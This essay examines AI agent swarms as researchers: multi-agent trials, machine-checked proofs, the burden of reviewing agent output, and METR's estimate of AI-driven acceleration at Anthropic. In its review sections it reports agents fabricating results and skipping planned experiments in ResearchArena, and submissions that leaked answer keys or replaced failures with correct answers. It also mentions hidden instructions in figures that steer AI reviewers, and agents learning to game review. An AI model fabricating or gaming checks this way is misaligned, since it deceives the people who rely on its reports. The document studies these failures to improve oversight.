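The laboratory trained each kind of model three times. The gap between the two kinds was almost a hundred times larger than the differences among the models trained from scratch, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But a badly tuned comparison model would lose by a similar margin every time. The laboratory had also assembled its training text afresh, and its comparison model scored quite differently from the earlier laboratory's. Several other laboratories, which never exchanged messages, tested whether growing a small model still beats training from scratch when the small model's own training is counted, and they did not all agree. The mayor has issued another call to settle the question.

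In some ways this is how a research field ought to work. One group identified a weakness in its own result, an independent group won funding to address it, and the disagreement is still on record. The laboratories also published failures, such as the finding that widening a model late in its training made it unusable.

It is still unclear how much the calls, judges and grants contributed to the result. Asaria and colleagues suspect that a central planner would have missed the accounting problem because it would have needed to know in advance that the problem mattered. To test this, they would have to give the same calls and computing credit to a central planner and to a swarm of unorganised agents, which they have not yet done. They do cite an earlier trial in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents on the same budget.

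### Teams, subagents and volunteers

Smaller trials have directly compared ways of organising agents on scored problems. *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compared a team of nine agents with Karpathy's single-agent loop, using the same language model and the same experiment compute for both. In the team, three analysts study past results and propose experiments, and the other six agents run them.

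The team has no manager. Its agents discuss the problem on a forum, split up among several directions and criticise proposals before using chip time on them. They keep a list of approaches that failed and repeat borderline successes with a different random seed. If a direction stops producing improvements, for example after ten failed experiments, they return to the discussion and can regroup.

On Karpathy's task of training a small language model, the team took 34 experiments to reach a level of error that the single agent reached after 65. When both then started from the team's best script, the team made seven further improvements, while the single agent made none in 100 experiments.

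The team needed about half as many experiments as the single agent, a better result than the usual economics of parallel research would suggest. If adding agents had mainly duplicated work, the team should have needed more. Criticising ideas before testing them seems to have more than made up for any duplication. The comparison held experiment compute equal, but nine agents that read and argue presumably cost more to run than one. That extra cost is worthwhile when experiments are expensive, but not when they take five minutes on a single chip.

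The team also did better than the single agent on 24 machine-learning tasks from biology and medicine, outranking an average of 74.4% of the human entries on the public leaderboards, compared with 66.1%. The standard errors were six and seven points, so this difference could be chance. A method that the team developed on one protein dataset generalized better than many of the agents' discoveries described earlier. It raised the average correlation between predictions and measurements from 0.657 to 0.700 when applied unchanged to all 217 datasets in a standard collection.

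Shen and colleagues compared a single agent with two kinds of group, also on a version of Karpathy's task. In the subagent version, three agents each propose a change and test it separately, and a coordinator tries to merge the changes that work. In the team version, three specialists (one each for architecture, the optimiser and efficiency) take turns editing the same script, for six turns in total, before anyone trains the model.

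Over 50 rounds with five-minute training runs, the subagents found seven improvements and the team found three. But the subagents could train up to four versions of the model per round, while the team normally trained one, so the team may well have found more improvements per training run.

The two groups also found different kinds of improvement. The subagents kept shrinking the same part of the network, round after round. The team changed several things at once, such as the attention pattern and the learning rate schedule, and found combinations that testing one change at a time would probably miss. But the team's scripts broke more often, because each specialist could introduce an error that the next one built on. Letting the agents talk freely made crashes far more common, so Shen and colleagues fixed the order in which they spoke. The single agent improved a little at first and then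 stalled.

The models in this trial were fairly weak, and stronger ones would presumably break the code less often. But a laboratory would still face a trade-off between having its agents test many small changes separately and having them work out a larger change together and test it once.

Neither trial used more than nine agents. According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy wanted autoresearch to involve far more so that it would imitate a community of PhD students rather than a single student. Volunteers soon built a version called autoresearch@home, to which anyone with a suitable chip could contribute an agent. Whenever one agent beat the best score so far, its script became the starting point for all the others.

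One autoresearch project grew from 13 agents to more than 80 in four days and completed over 2,300 experiments, according to besthub.dev's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights*. Nobody assigned tasks, but some agents took to running experiments, others to verifying them or analysing the statistics. The volume was modest, since at five minutes per experiment, two chips running without a break could have completed about as many in that time. Ideas were plentiful, and one agent alone generated 5,895 hypotheses that nobody tested.

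Many of the reported improvements may have been luck. One agent trained a model from 100 random starting points and found that the score varied by about 0.002 bits per byte, as large as many of the claimed gains. If that figure is the standard deviation, the luckiest of 1,000 useless changes would appear to improve the score by about 0.006. The project's largest listed gain, from taking more training steps on smaller batches of text, was 0.007. Sharing a baseline makes this problem worse, because one agent's lucky result immediately becomes the baseline for all the others.

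Some of the findings may also apply only to five-minute training runs. The agents concluded that a 12-layer model was better than a 16-layer one, but the larger model completed 23% fewer training steps in the time allowed. It might well do better than the smaller model in a longer run.

### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

The most impressive result from a large group of agents is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow could break down, with some quantity in the equations becoming infinite. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents running an unreleased OpenAI model proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and OpenAI has said it will not claim the $1 million prize.

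*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that the agents found the proof in 88 hours and that writing and checking it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step, took another 17. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented the original proof and the Lean version together. The Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result from the day it was announced, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

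Ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours, which equals about 440 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. They wrote about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and produce), or about ten million words per agent. By an outside estimate, that much usage would cost several million dollars, perhaps ten million.

Far fewer agents can also produce a large advance. A month earlier, an unreleased Claude model had proved that more than 66% of the zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis lie where the hypothesis places them, raising the proven share from about 42%. It used around sixty subagents and 31 million tokens, about a four-thousandth of the tokens OpenAI used. This shows that the number of agents is a poor measure of what a group can achieve, but not that OpenAI used too many, because the problems are different.

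People had also come close to the Navier–Stokes result. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, working with Claude and Codex for about a year, had proved that two related systems of equations can break down in the same way, and they posted their proofs the day before OpenAI's announcement. Their work built on that of the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster says OpenAI started its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his Codex prompts. If Buckmaster is right about the timing, the human community supplied valuable information by showing that the problem was ready to be solved.

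### Why the same approach is harder with experiments

Mathematical results are unusually easy to combine. Once Lean has verified an intermediate result, any other agent can use it without repeating the work or trusting the agent that produced it. But errors in experimental findings carry over into later work that relies on them. If a project rests on ten earlier findings, and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, there is only a 35% chance that all ten are. Agents can reduce the risk by repeating the experiments, but each repetition may take as much work as the original.

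Proofs also don't have to wait for training runs, so the agents at OpenAI could try an argument, find the flaw and try another as fast as the model ran. In 88 hours, a line of research that required day-long experiments, one after another, would complete three, however many agents worked on it.

Unlike a theorem, which covers every case it describes, the 30% saving in Research City is an experimental result that covers only the models, training text and settings tested. Further checks on models of the same size cannot establish that it holds for a model a thousand times larger.

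The agents at OpenAI also started with a precise question that mathematicians had long agreed was important. Even in mathematics, people have to make sure that the computer has checked the right statement. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes an OpenAI paper on how fast computers can multiply matrices. The paper's theorem covers methods that use division, but its Lean proof covers only those that don't. Even a correct proof may not help people much at first. Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis exists only in Lean, and mathematicians are now organising a project to produce a version they can read.

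Machine-learning research has more of these problems, and a computer can settle fewer of them. For example, the laboratories in Research City should count the cost of the small model if a company would have to train one specially, but not if it already has one.

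## Who checks the results?

Suppose 1,000 agents each write one report a week, and a person needs four hours to review a report properly. That makes 4,000 hours of reviewing a week, which is full-time work for 100 people. If each agent instead reports on a new experiment every day, including weekends, the reviewing requires 700 people.

Human research fields can keep up with reviewing because people write slowly. A researcher who writes two papers a year, each needing three four-hour reviews, creates 24 hours of work for colleagues and can do the same amount of reviewing for others in three working days. An agent that writes 52 reports a year creates 208 hours of work, even if each report gets only one four-hour review.

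Those reviews would also miss many errors. In controlled trials cited in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that experimenters had planted in manuscripts, and training helped little. If 200 of the 1,000 weekly reports contained a serious error, reviewers who caught a third of those errors would miss about 133.

### Seven months of reading

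Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira of Purdue University, who wrote that paper, built up such a backlog in a few weeks of 2026, using one computer and $800 a month in AI subscriptions. They assigned groups of agents a single topic or a whole field, such as optimisation problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. They also provided papers, software and a standing instruction to make real, correct and useful progress and not to stop. They contributed no scientific ideas. Every result had to pass a review by another agent with no memory of the work.

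The agents produced material for 45 papers in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. In a sixth area, catalysis, they proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments. Gusev and Bernal Neira assume that each of these 53 items would take three working days to check, or about 160 working days in total, which is more than seven months for one person. They think three days is probably too short for a paper-length draft.

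Reviewing the work could easily cost more than producing it. At standard prices, the agents' usage in the first four weeks would have cost a little over $15,000, or roughly $280 per item. Three days of a reviewer's time at $50 an hour costs $1,200.

Gusev and Bernal Neira had checked only part of the material when they released it, and had found no major scientific error in that part. They had not yet examined whether the agents' computer-checked proofs established the claims in the drafts.

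Agents found every error the two researchers knew of, including some major ones, before any person looked. In one project, agents reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems, with a program checking each certificate. Agents later audited that program and found that it accepted steps it should have rejected. Only 188 of the bounds passed a recheck, and a new run raised the number to 203. So agents can find serious faults in the tools they rely on, but the first result had already passed their own checks.

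### Where the time goes

Scientists who use AI as an assistant also have to check what it produces. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Of those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. The other 54% keep at least three-quarters of the time they save. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. These are their own estimates, and two of the three organisations behind the survey, Google and Google DeepMind, develop AI.

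The burden also reaches services the whole field shares, such as preprint servers. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite early measurements that link generative AI use to 36% to 60% higher preprint output. A server that could not keep up might limit each person to, say, two papers a month.

A limit on submissions per person cannot hold down the total if more people submit, but it would keep a large population of agents from posting all their reports. A thousand agents that each wrote one report a week would need more than 2,000 human submitters, so they would have to set up their own archive, as the 936 agents did.

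### Can agents do the checking?

Agents can review fast enough. In the last week of the 936-agent study, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, according to Maier. That is less than four cents a review. At that price, three reviews of every report that 1,000 agents write in a year would cost about $5,800.

The quality of the reviews is a bigger problem. The journal tested referees who saw only the text of a paper, giving them 16 flawed drafts and 16 corrected versions. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected ones. If half the drafts have the flaw, a draft that draws the objection has a 52% chance (11 in 21) of having it, compared with 50% for a draft picked at random.

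The referees repeated the objection because the corrected versions described the limitation. The journal's editor, also an agent, wrote that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Some of the repeated objections may have been fair, since admitting a weakness doesn't remove it, but they didn't help in deciding which papers to trust.

A guest editor turned 276 criticisms from the reviews into scripts and ran them on the data that came with the studies. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees had raised many fatal objections but couldn't reliably tell which ones were fatal. The scripts may contain mistakes, so a careful journal would have a second agent write each test independently.

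Reading the code also helped. When the referees stopped because the journal had run out of credit, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one submission, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. Another gave the model the functions it was meant to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

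Less than two minutes after the editor warned the others, another agent checked its own submission, found that answers had leaked into the test, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant. A referee who saw only the text would have had little chance of finding the leak.

### Papers that look better than their experiments

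Researchers at Cornell University also compared reviews with and without the code in ResearchArena, a larger test described in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*. They had three agents write 117 papers on 13 computer science topics. An automated reviewer from Stanford scored the text alone on a 10-point scale. Papers by Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, averaged 5.45. Human submissions to ICLR 2025 averaged 5.42 from the same reviewer, after weighting for the conference's acceptance rate.

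Matching that average means little, because the automated reviewer barely separated good papers from bad ones. Its scores averaged 5.59 for the human papers that ICLR accepted and 5.34 for those that ICLR rejected, a gap of 0.25 points. The human reviewers' scores for the two groups were 1.52 points apart. This comparison favors the human reviewers, since their scores helped decide which papers ICLR accepted, but 0.25 points is still a very small gap.

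The Cornell team then had the three agents review every paper again with access to the code and logs. Average scores fell by between 0.42 and 0.86 points, depending on which agent had written the papers. The researchers also inspected the papers by hand and found three main failures:

| Share of papers with the failure | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
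| Fabricated results: the paper does not match the code or its output | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Underpowered experiments: too small or narrow for the question | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Missing work: the agent did not carry out the experiments as planned | 18% | 21% | 33% |

An invented number looks the same as a real one in a finished paper, so a text-only reviewer can't detect most of the fabrication. Small experiments are easier to spot, but the automated reviewers gave the agents credit for honesty about negative results, which human reviewers would not have counted as a strength. Polished presentation also misled the text-only reviewer. Kimi Code's papers on topics that needed graphics chips scored 0.2 points higher than its other papers when reviewers saw only the text, but half a point lower when they could also see the code. Papers on those topics follow familiar formats that are easy to imitate,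 but their experiments are harder to run correctly.

These models are now several generations old, and later results from *Into the Unknown* suggest that the best agents keep much more accurate records. But an accurately reported experiment can still be inadequate. Codex had the fewest fabricated results in ResearchArena, yet two-fifths of its papers relied on experiments that were too small, which it often honestly described as pilot studies.

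### A thousand referees with the same blind spots

If one referee is unreliable, an editor can ask several and average their scores. How much this helps depends on whether the referees make the same mistakes. Suppose every referee's score has an error of the same typical size, and the errors of any two referees have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of n scores is then as accurate as the average from this many fully independent referees:

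n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0.1, a thousand referees count as about ten independent ones (1,000 ÷ 100.9). However many referees there are, they can't count as more than 1 ÷ r.

| Correlation between errors | 9 referees count as | 100 count as | 1,000 count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.44 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

The last row is based on a real panel of nine AI judges. In a study cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, the judges shared so many errors that they were worth about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. If that correlation held for a panel of 1,000 judges, they would be worth only about 2.3 independent votes.

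Copies of one model could do even worse at finding a particular flaw. If a model can't detect one flaw in ten, a thousand copies of it will all miss the same flaws. The agent that wrote the paper may well run on the same model, and if so, it probably missed them too. Maier reports that many of the 936 agents shared blind spots because they ran on the same model.

Authors can also exploit a weakness that many referees share. Torres describes cases where instructions hidden in published figures could steer AI reviewers. A trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on its other copies. Agents rewarded for passing review could discover such tricks by trial and error, much as the agents on scored problems learned to game the score.

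### Better checks

Running the code gives a referee evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. *FactReview* (2026) describes a reviewing system that runs the code and makes sure its experiment matches the conditions in the paper's claim. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), agents reran researchers' published code and found, for example, that one paper gave a setting its code did not use. The original researchers confirmed two of the errors, but no human reviewed the other findings.

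Outsiders often lack the records they need to repeat a run exactly. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of 24 systems, found that 83% had released their code but only 38% had released the random seeds or a trace of what the program did. This is easy to fix, because an agent can save both automatically.

Chips are a harder limit on checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that AI has made ideas easier to produce, but testing them is still slow and expensive, especially in laboratory science. Machine-learning researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, but repeating every training run in full would leave them enough chips for only half as many new experiments. Recalculating a paper's main numbers from its saved output takes far less computing. Agents in the 936-agent study did this in their audits and reproduced every claim they tested. But recalculating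 can't reveal an error already in the output, such as a leaked answer.

Separate agents can check a result by replicating it. If the second agent writes its own code from a description of the experiment, it won't automatically repeat a bug in the original, though copies of the same model may still misread the description in the same way. Replication costs at least as much as a rerun, so a laboratory might replicate only the results that others want to use. If one result in 20 attracts follow-up work, replicating each of those three times adds about 15% to the cost of experiments.

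Using models from different companies should reduce such shared errors. If errors have a correlation of 0.4 within a model family and 0.2 between families, ten referees from one family count as 2.2 independent ones, and ten split evenly between two families count as 2.8. This gain is useful and costs little extra money, but it is small compared with the gain from running a decisive test. Gusev and Bernal Neira had OpenAI's and Anthropic's models check each other's work, and they also expect this to reduce the correlation but not remove it.

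*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, by Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam, presents MoltJournal, an experimental journal for research agents that combines several safeguards. The people or organisations that operate agents earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them to submit papers, so the supply of reviews grows with the number of submissions. Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different model families. They judge whether a claim is sound separately from whether it is important, which gives replications and negative results a fair chance of publication. A public log records the reviews and decisions so that others can challenge them.

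Agents can already produce plenty of reviews at four cents each, so they don't really need credits to encourage more. Reviews that can distinguish a flawed paper from a corrected one are still scarce. If the journal gives credit for reviews based only on reading the text, agents have little reason to spend more on running the code.

Törnberg warns that credits may encourage superficial reviews and collusion, and that rules based on human institutions may not work for agents. He proposes giving different rules to matched populations of agents and comparing how many known errors each catches. MoltJournal's rules are reasonable, but they remain untested until someone runs that experiment.

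### When the numbers are right and the conclusion is wrong

All these checks work best on questions with a definite answer, such as whether a number in the paper matches the output or whether the code does what the paper describes. Maier concludes that the 936 agents were reliable on such questions but much less reliable at judging what the numbers meant. *Beyond the Text* (2026), which presents a system for checking papers against their code, describes a similar limit of its own method, since a paper and its code can agree perfectly while the experiment rests on a bad assumption.

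Some of the agents once plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests, and described the result as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Recalculating the plot from the same data would have produced the same pattern, so someone had to ask whether the data measured self-improvement.

Null results cause a less obvious version of this problem, because the 936 agents usually treated them as proof of no effect. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas, half of which work, with experiments so small that they detect a real effect only 30% of the time. It will get null results for 350 of the ideas that work. If one in twenty of the useless ideas passes by luck, the other 475 will also give null results. About 42% of the null results would then come from ideas that work, and rerunning the code with the same seeds and data would reproduce them all. If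 other agents treat these results as proof, they will abandon hundreds of good ideas.

A program can catch some of these mistakes by calculating how large an effect had to be for the experiment to detect it, then rejecting any claim the experiment wasn't sensitive enough to support. But somebody first has to decide how large an effect would matter, and that depends on how the result will be used. Other errors of interpretation are harder to catch with a rule. In a study that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, agents reviewing student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context.

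This suggests having agents and software check the numbers while people interpret them, at least for now. If that cut the time a person spends on each review from four hours to one, 1,000 agents would need 25 full-time reviewers instead of 100. The reviewers would have to be able to judge whether an experiment answers its question, and most laboratories would rather have people with that skill doing research.

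Gusev and Bernal Neira doubt that people should review everything agents produce. They argue that anyone whose career depended on it would be tempted to approve more than they could read. They propose instead that experts check a random sample of the claims agents have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change.

Auditing a sample of 50 reports out of 1,000 would take 200 hours, or a week's work for five people. If five of the 50 were wrong, the error rate for the whole batch would probably lie between about 3% and 22%. Repeating the audit every week would narrow that range, but it would not identify the wrong reports among the 950 that nobody had read. Agents would still need to replicate a result before building on it. The audit's accuracy also depends on the experts' judgment, and experts often disagree on open-ended questions.

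## How much has AI sped up research inside AI companies?

In most of the trials described so far, agents worked on an assigned problem with little help. AI companies instead use agents alongside their own researchers, who choose the questions and judge the answers. If this speeds up research, the companies' models should be improving faster than before. In the second half of 2026, METR investigated whether this was happening at Anthropic.

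### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

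METR published its findings on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The data include models that Anthropic never released, dated from the day most employees could use them. An outsider who sees only public releases would miss some of the recent progress.

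METR estimated that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's index may have underrated its earlier models, which would make the recent growth look steeper than it was. Or competitors may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's own scores may be the better guide.

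Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's staff disagreed on some points.

### How much of the gain came from AI?

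*METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current gain, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

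If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old one. Progress would therefore be about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it. If the pace has risen only 1.4-fold, the same calculation gives 1.3.

A similar acceleration happened before agents could do much research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies started building reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A good new training method can apparently produce a speed-up as large as the one METR measured. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so it already includes almost all of that earlier gain, but the timing of a speed-up doesn't show what caused it.

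### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could share its broadest conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence.

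The hidden evidence may not settle the question either. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no sign of diminishing returns strong enough to prevent it. These findings matter most for predicting what happens next, but they are among the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

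Anthropic's own public estimate had been slightly lower. In August it reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). In the private version of the report, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private report's indicators.

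The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. The policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as at least twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

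### Anthropic's own measures

The simplest measure is the amount of code. Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic counts the lines and divides by the number of people who contributed code in the past year.

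A line count doesn't measure what the code does. An agent may use 200 lines where a person would use 100, or build a display that nobody would have bothered to build by hand. Anthropic itself wrote that the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the source of the estimate that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic produced it:

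1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories, some broad and some narrow.
3. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI they used.
4. A separate copy of Claude graded each kind on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (AI works entirely alone).

At level 4, "Leads", a person still supervises. In February, under 1% of the work had reached that level. By August, more than 90% had reached at least the level at which Claude collaborates with people.

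This measure covers far more of a researcher's job than counting code does. But the model judged its own contribution, and the copy that did the judging may share the other copy's misconceptions about how people work. The rise from under 1% to 26% could also exaggerate the change. If Claude was already doing almost half of many tasks in February, a modest improvement would have moved all of them past half.

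Anthropic has also surveyed its employees. In May, METR (2026) concluded that one survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In informal Slack polls in October, some staff estimated a speed-up as high as 12 times. METR gave these answers little weight because respondents had not thought about them for long.

METR had good reason to distrust people's own reports of how much AI speeds them up. In a randomised trial in early 2025, it allowed experienced software developers to use AI on some tasks but not on others. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Today's tools are far better, but people may still misjudge how much time the tools save.

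### The work that stays slow

Suppose a share s of a researcher's time goes on work that AI doesn't speed up, and AI makes everything else k times as fast. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

However large k becomes, this can't exceed 1 ÷ s. Computer scientists know the rule as Amdahl's law.

| Speed-up of the other work (k) | Overall, if half the time is unaffected (s = 0.5) | Overall, if a tenth is unaffected (s = 0.1) |
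|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 1.8 times | 4.7 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 9.2 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 10 times |

If meetings, reading and deciding what to try take up half of a researcher's time, and coding takes up the rest, then even instant coding would only double the pace of research. Making coding 100 times faster instead of 8 times faster would raise the overall speedup from about 1.8 times to 2 times. Reducing the share of work that AI doesn't speed up from a half to a tenth would raise the maximum speedup from 2 times to 10 times.

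By the same rule, if the work that Claude leads used to take the estimated 26% of people's time and now took none, while everything else took as long as before, research would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from the tasks on which people and Claude still work together.

A developer responding to an analysis of Anthropic's code output said their team can now test many more product ideas in code. The main constraint is now coming up with ideas, and the team finds good ones about as often as before.

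### What eight times the code might mean

That analysis is by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, who tried in 2026 to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be if they produce eight times as much code. He was giving his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. He assumed that code and everything else a researcher does contribute equally:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

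If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by √8, or 2.83 times.

This is more than the limit of 2 for a researcher who spends half the time on work that AI doesn't speed up. That limit assumes that every project needs the same mix of coding and other work. In Kwa's formula, researchers can change the mix, for example by running an extra experiment instead of debating what it would show.

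Nobody knows how easily coding can replace other work, so Kwa tried different values for the elasticity of substitution. He also assumed that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. His model then gives these results for an eightfold rise in code:

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Speed-up of the researcher |
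|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The last column hardly changes because each elasticity has to fit the same eightfold rise in code. If coding can't easily replace other work, researchers soon have all the code they need and spend their time elsewhere, so they would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast. If coding easily replaces other work, they spend most of the day on it, and a smaller gain per hour is enough. An elasticity of zero is impossible in this model because each project would then need a fixed mix of coding and other work, and researchers would at most double their code.

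The result depends on the new lines of code being as valuable as the old ones. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the researcher's speed-up is 2.1. One of Kwa's colleagues also suspects that about half of the code has very little value. If that is right and the code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, the increase in useful code would be about 2.7-fold and the speed-up would be 1.6.

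AI may also help least with the most important code, such as the code for a large training run, and people may spend more time coding than is useful because it has become more fun. After considering all this, Kwa still thinks the speed-up is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. I would be cautious about the lower bound of 2, since the corrections can easily add up.

 

### From faster researchers to faster progress

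Kwa's figure describes how fast researchers work, while METR's describes how fast the models improve. Improving models also takes compute, which AI assistance doesn't supply. By a rough rule that Kwa cites, making researchers 2.83 times as fast makes research and development as a whole 1.77 times as fast, and researchers would have to be 3.5 times as fast to double the overall pace.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backward from METR's doubling of the rate of AI progress to estimate how much faster researchers are improving algorithms. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Models improve through both larger training runs and better algorithms. If each used to supply half the progress and training compute still grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total.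 Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of the overall gain, so making progress two to three times faster requires labour to be four to nine times faster. Good ideas also run out sooner when research moves faster, so Cotra guesses that the labour speedup needed may currently be about tenfold.

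She notes that a tenfold speed-up is close to the 12-fold one that some Anthropic staff reported. But it is far above the 2.8-fold speed-up that Kwa's simple formula gives for the second quarter, and a more than threefold increase within a few months is hard to believe. Both calculations also weight two inputs equally, with little evidence for doing so, so either result could be far wrong.

Earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. By its definition, AI would have to help as much as if every employee did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. That would help more than having four times as many employees, because they would duplicate some of each other's work.

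### Does the trend lead to full automation?

Mowshowitz reads METR's assessment as a sign that AI could soon improve itself without people. He writes that, by a naive extrapolation, this is less than a year away, and that there is no clear bottleneck. He also quotes the forecaster Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation measure. Todd projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research may be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

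The projection relies on a measure that Anthropic has published for only a short period. It also assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first. That is doubtful if the remaining tasks are choosing problems and interpreting unclear results, where agents have done worst. People may keep supervising for some time after Claude leads most of the work.

METR said its estimate might overstate the gain. The acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and not extend to "messy" ones. Benchmark results could then improve twice as fast while research judgment improved much more slowly, which would fit the results from *Into the Unknown*.

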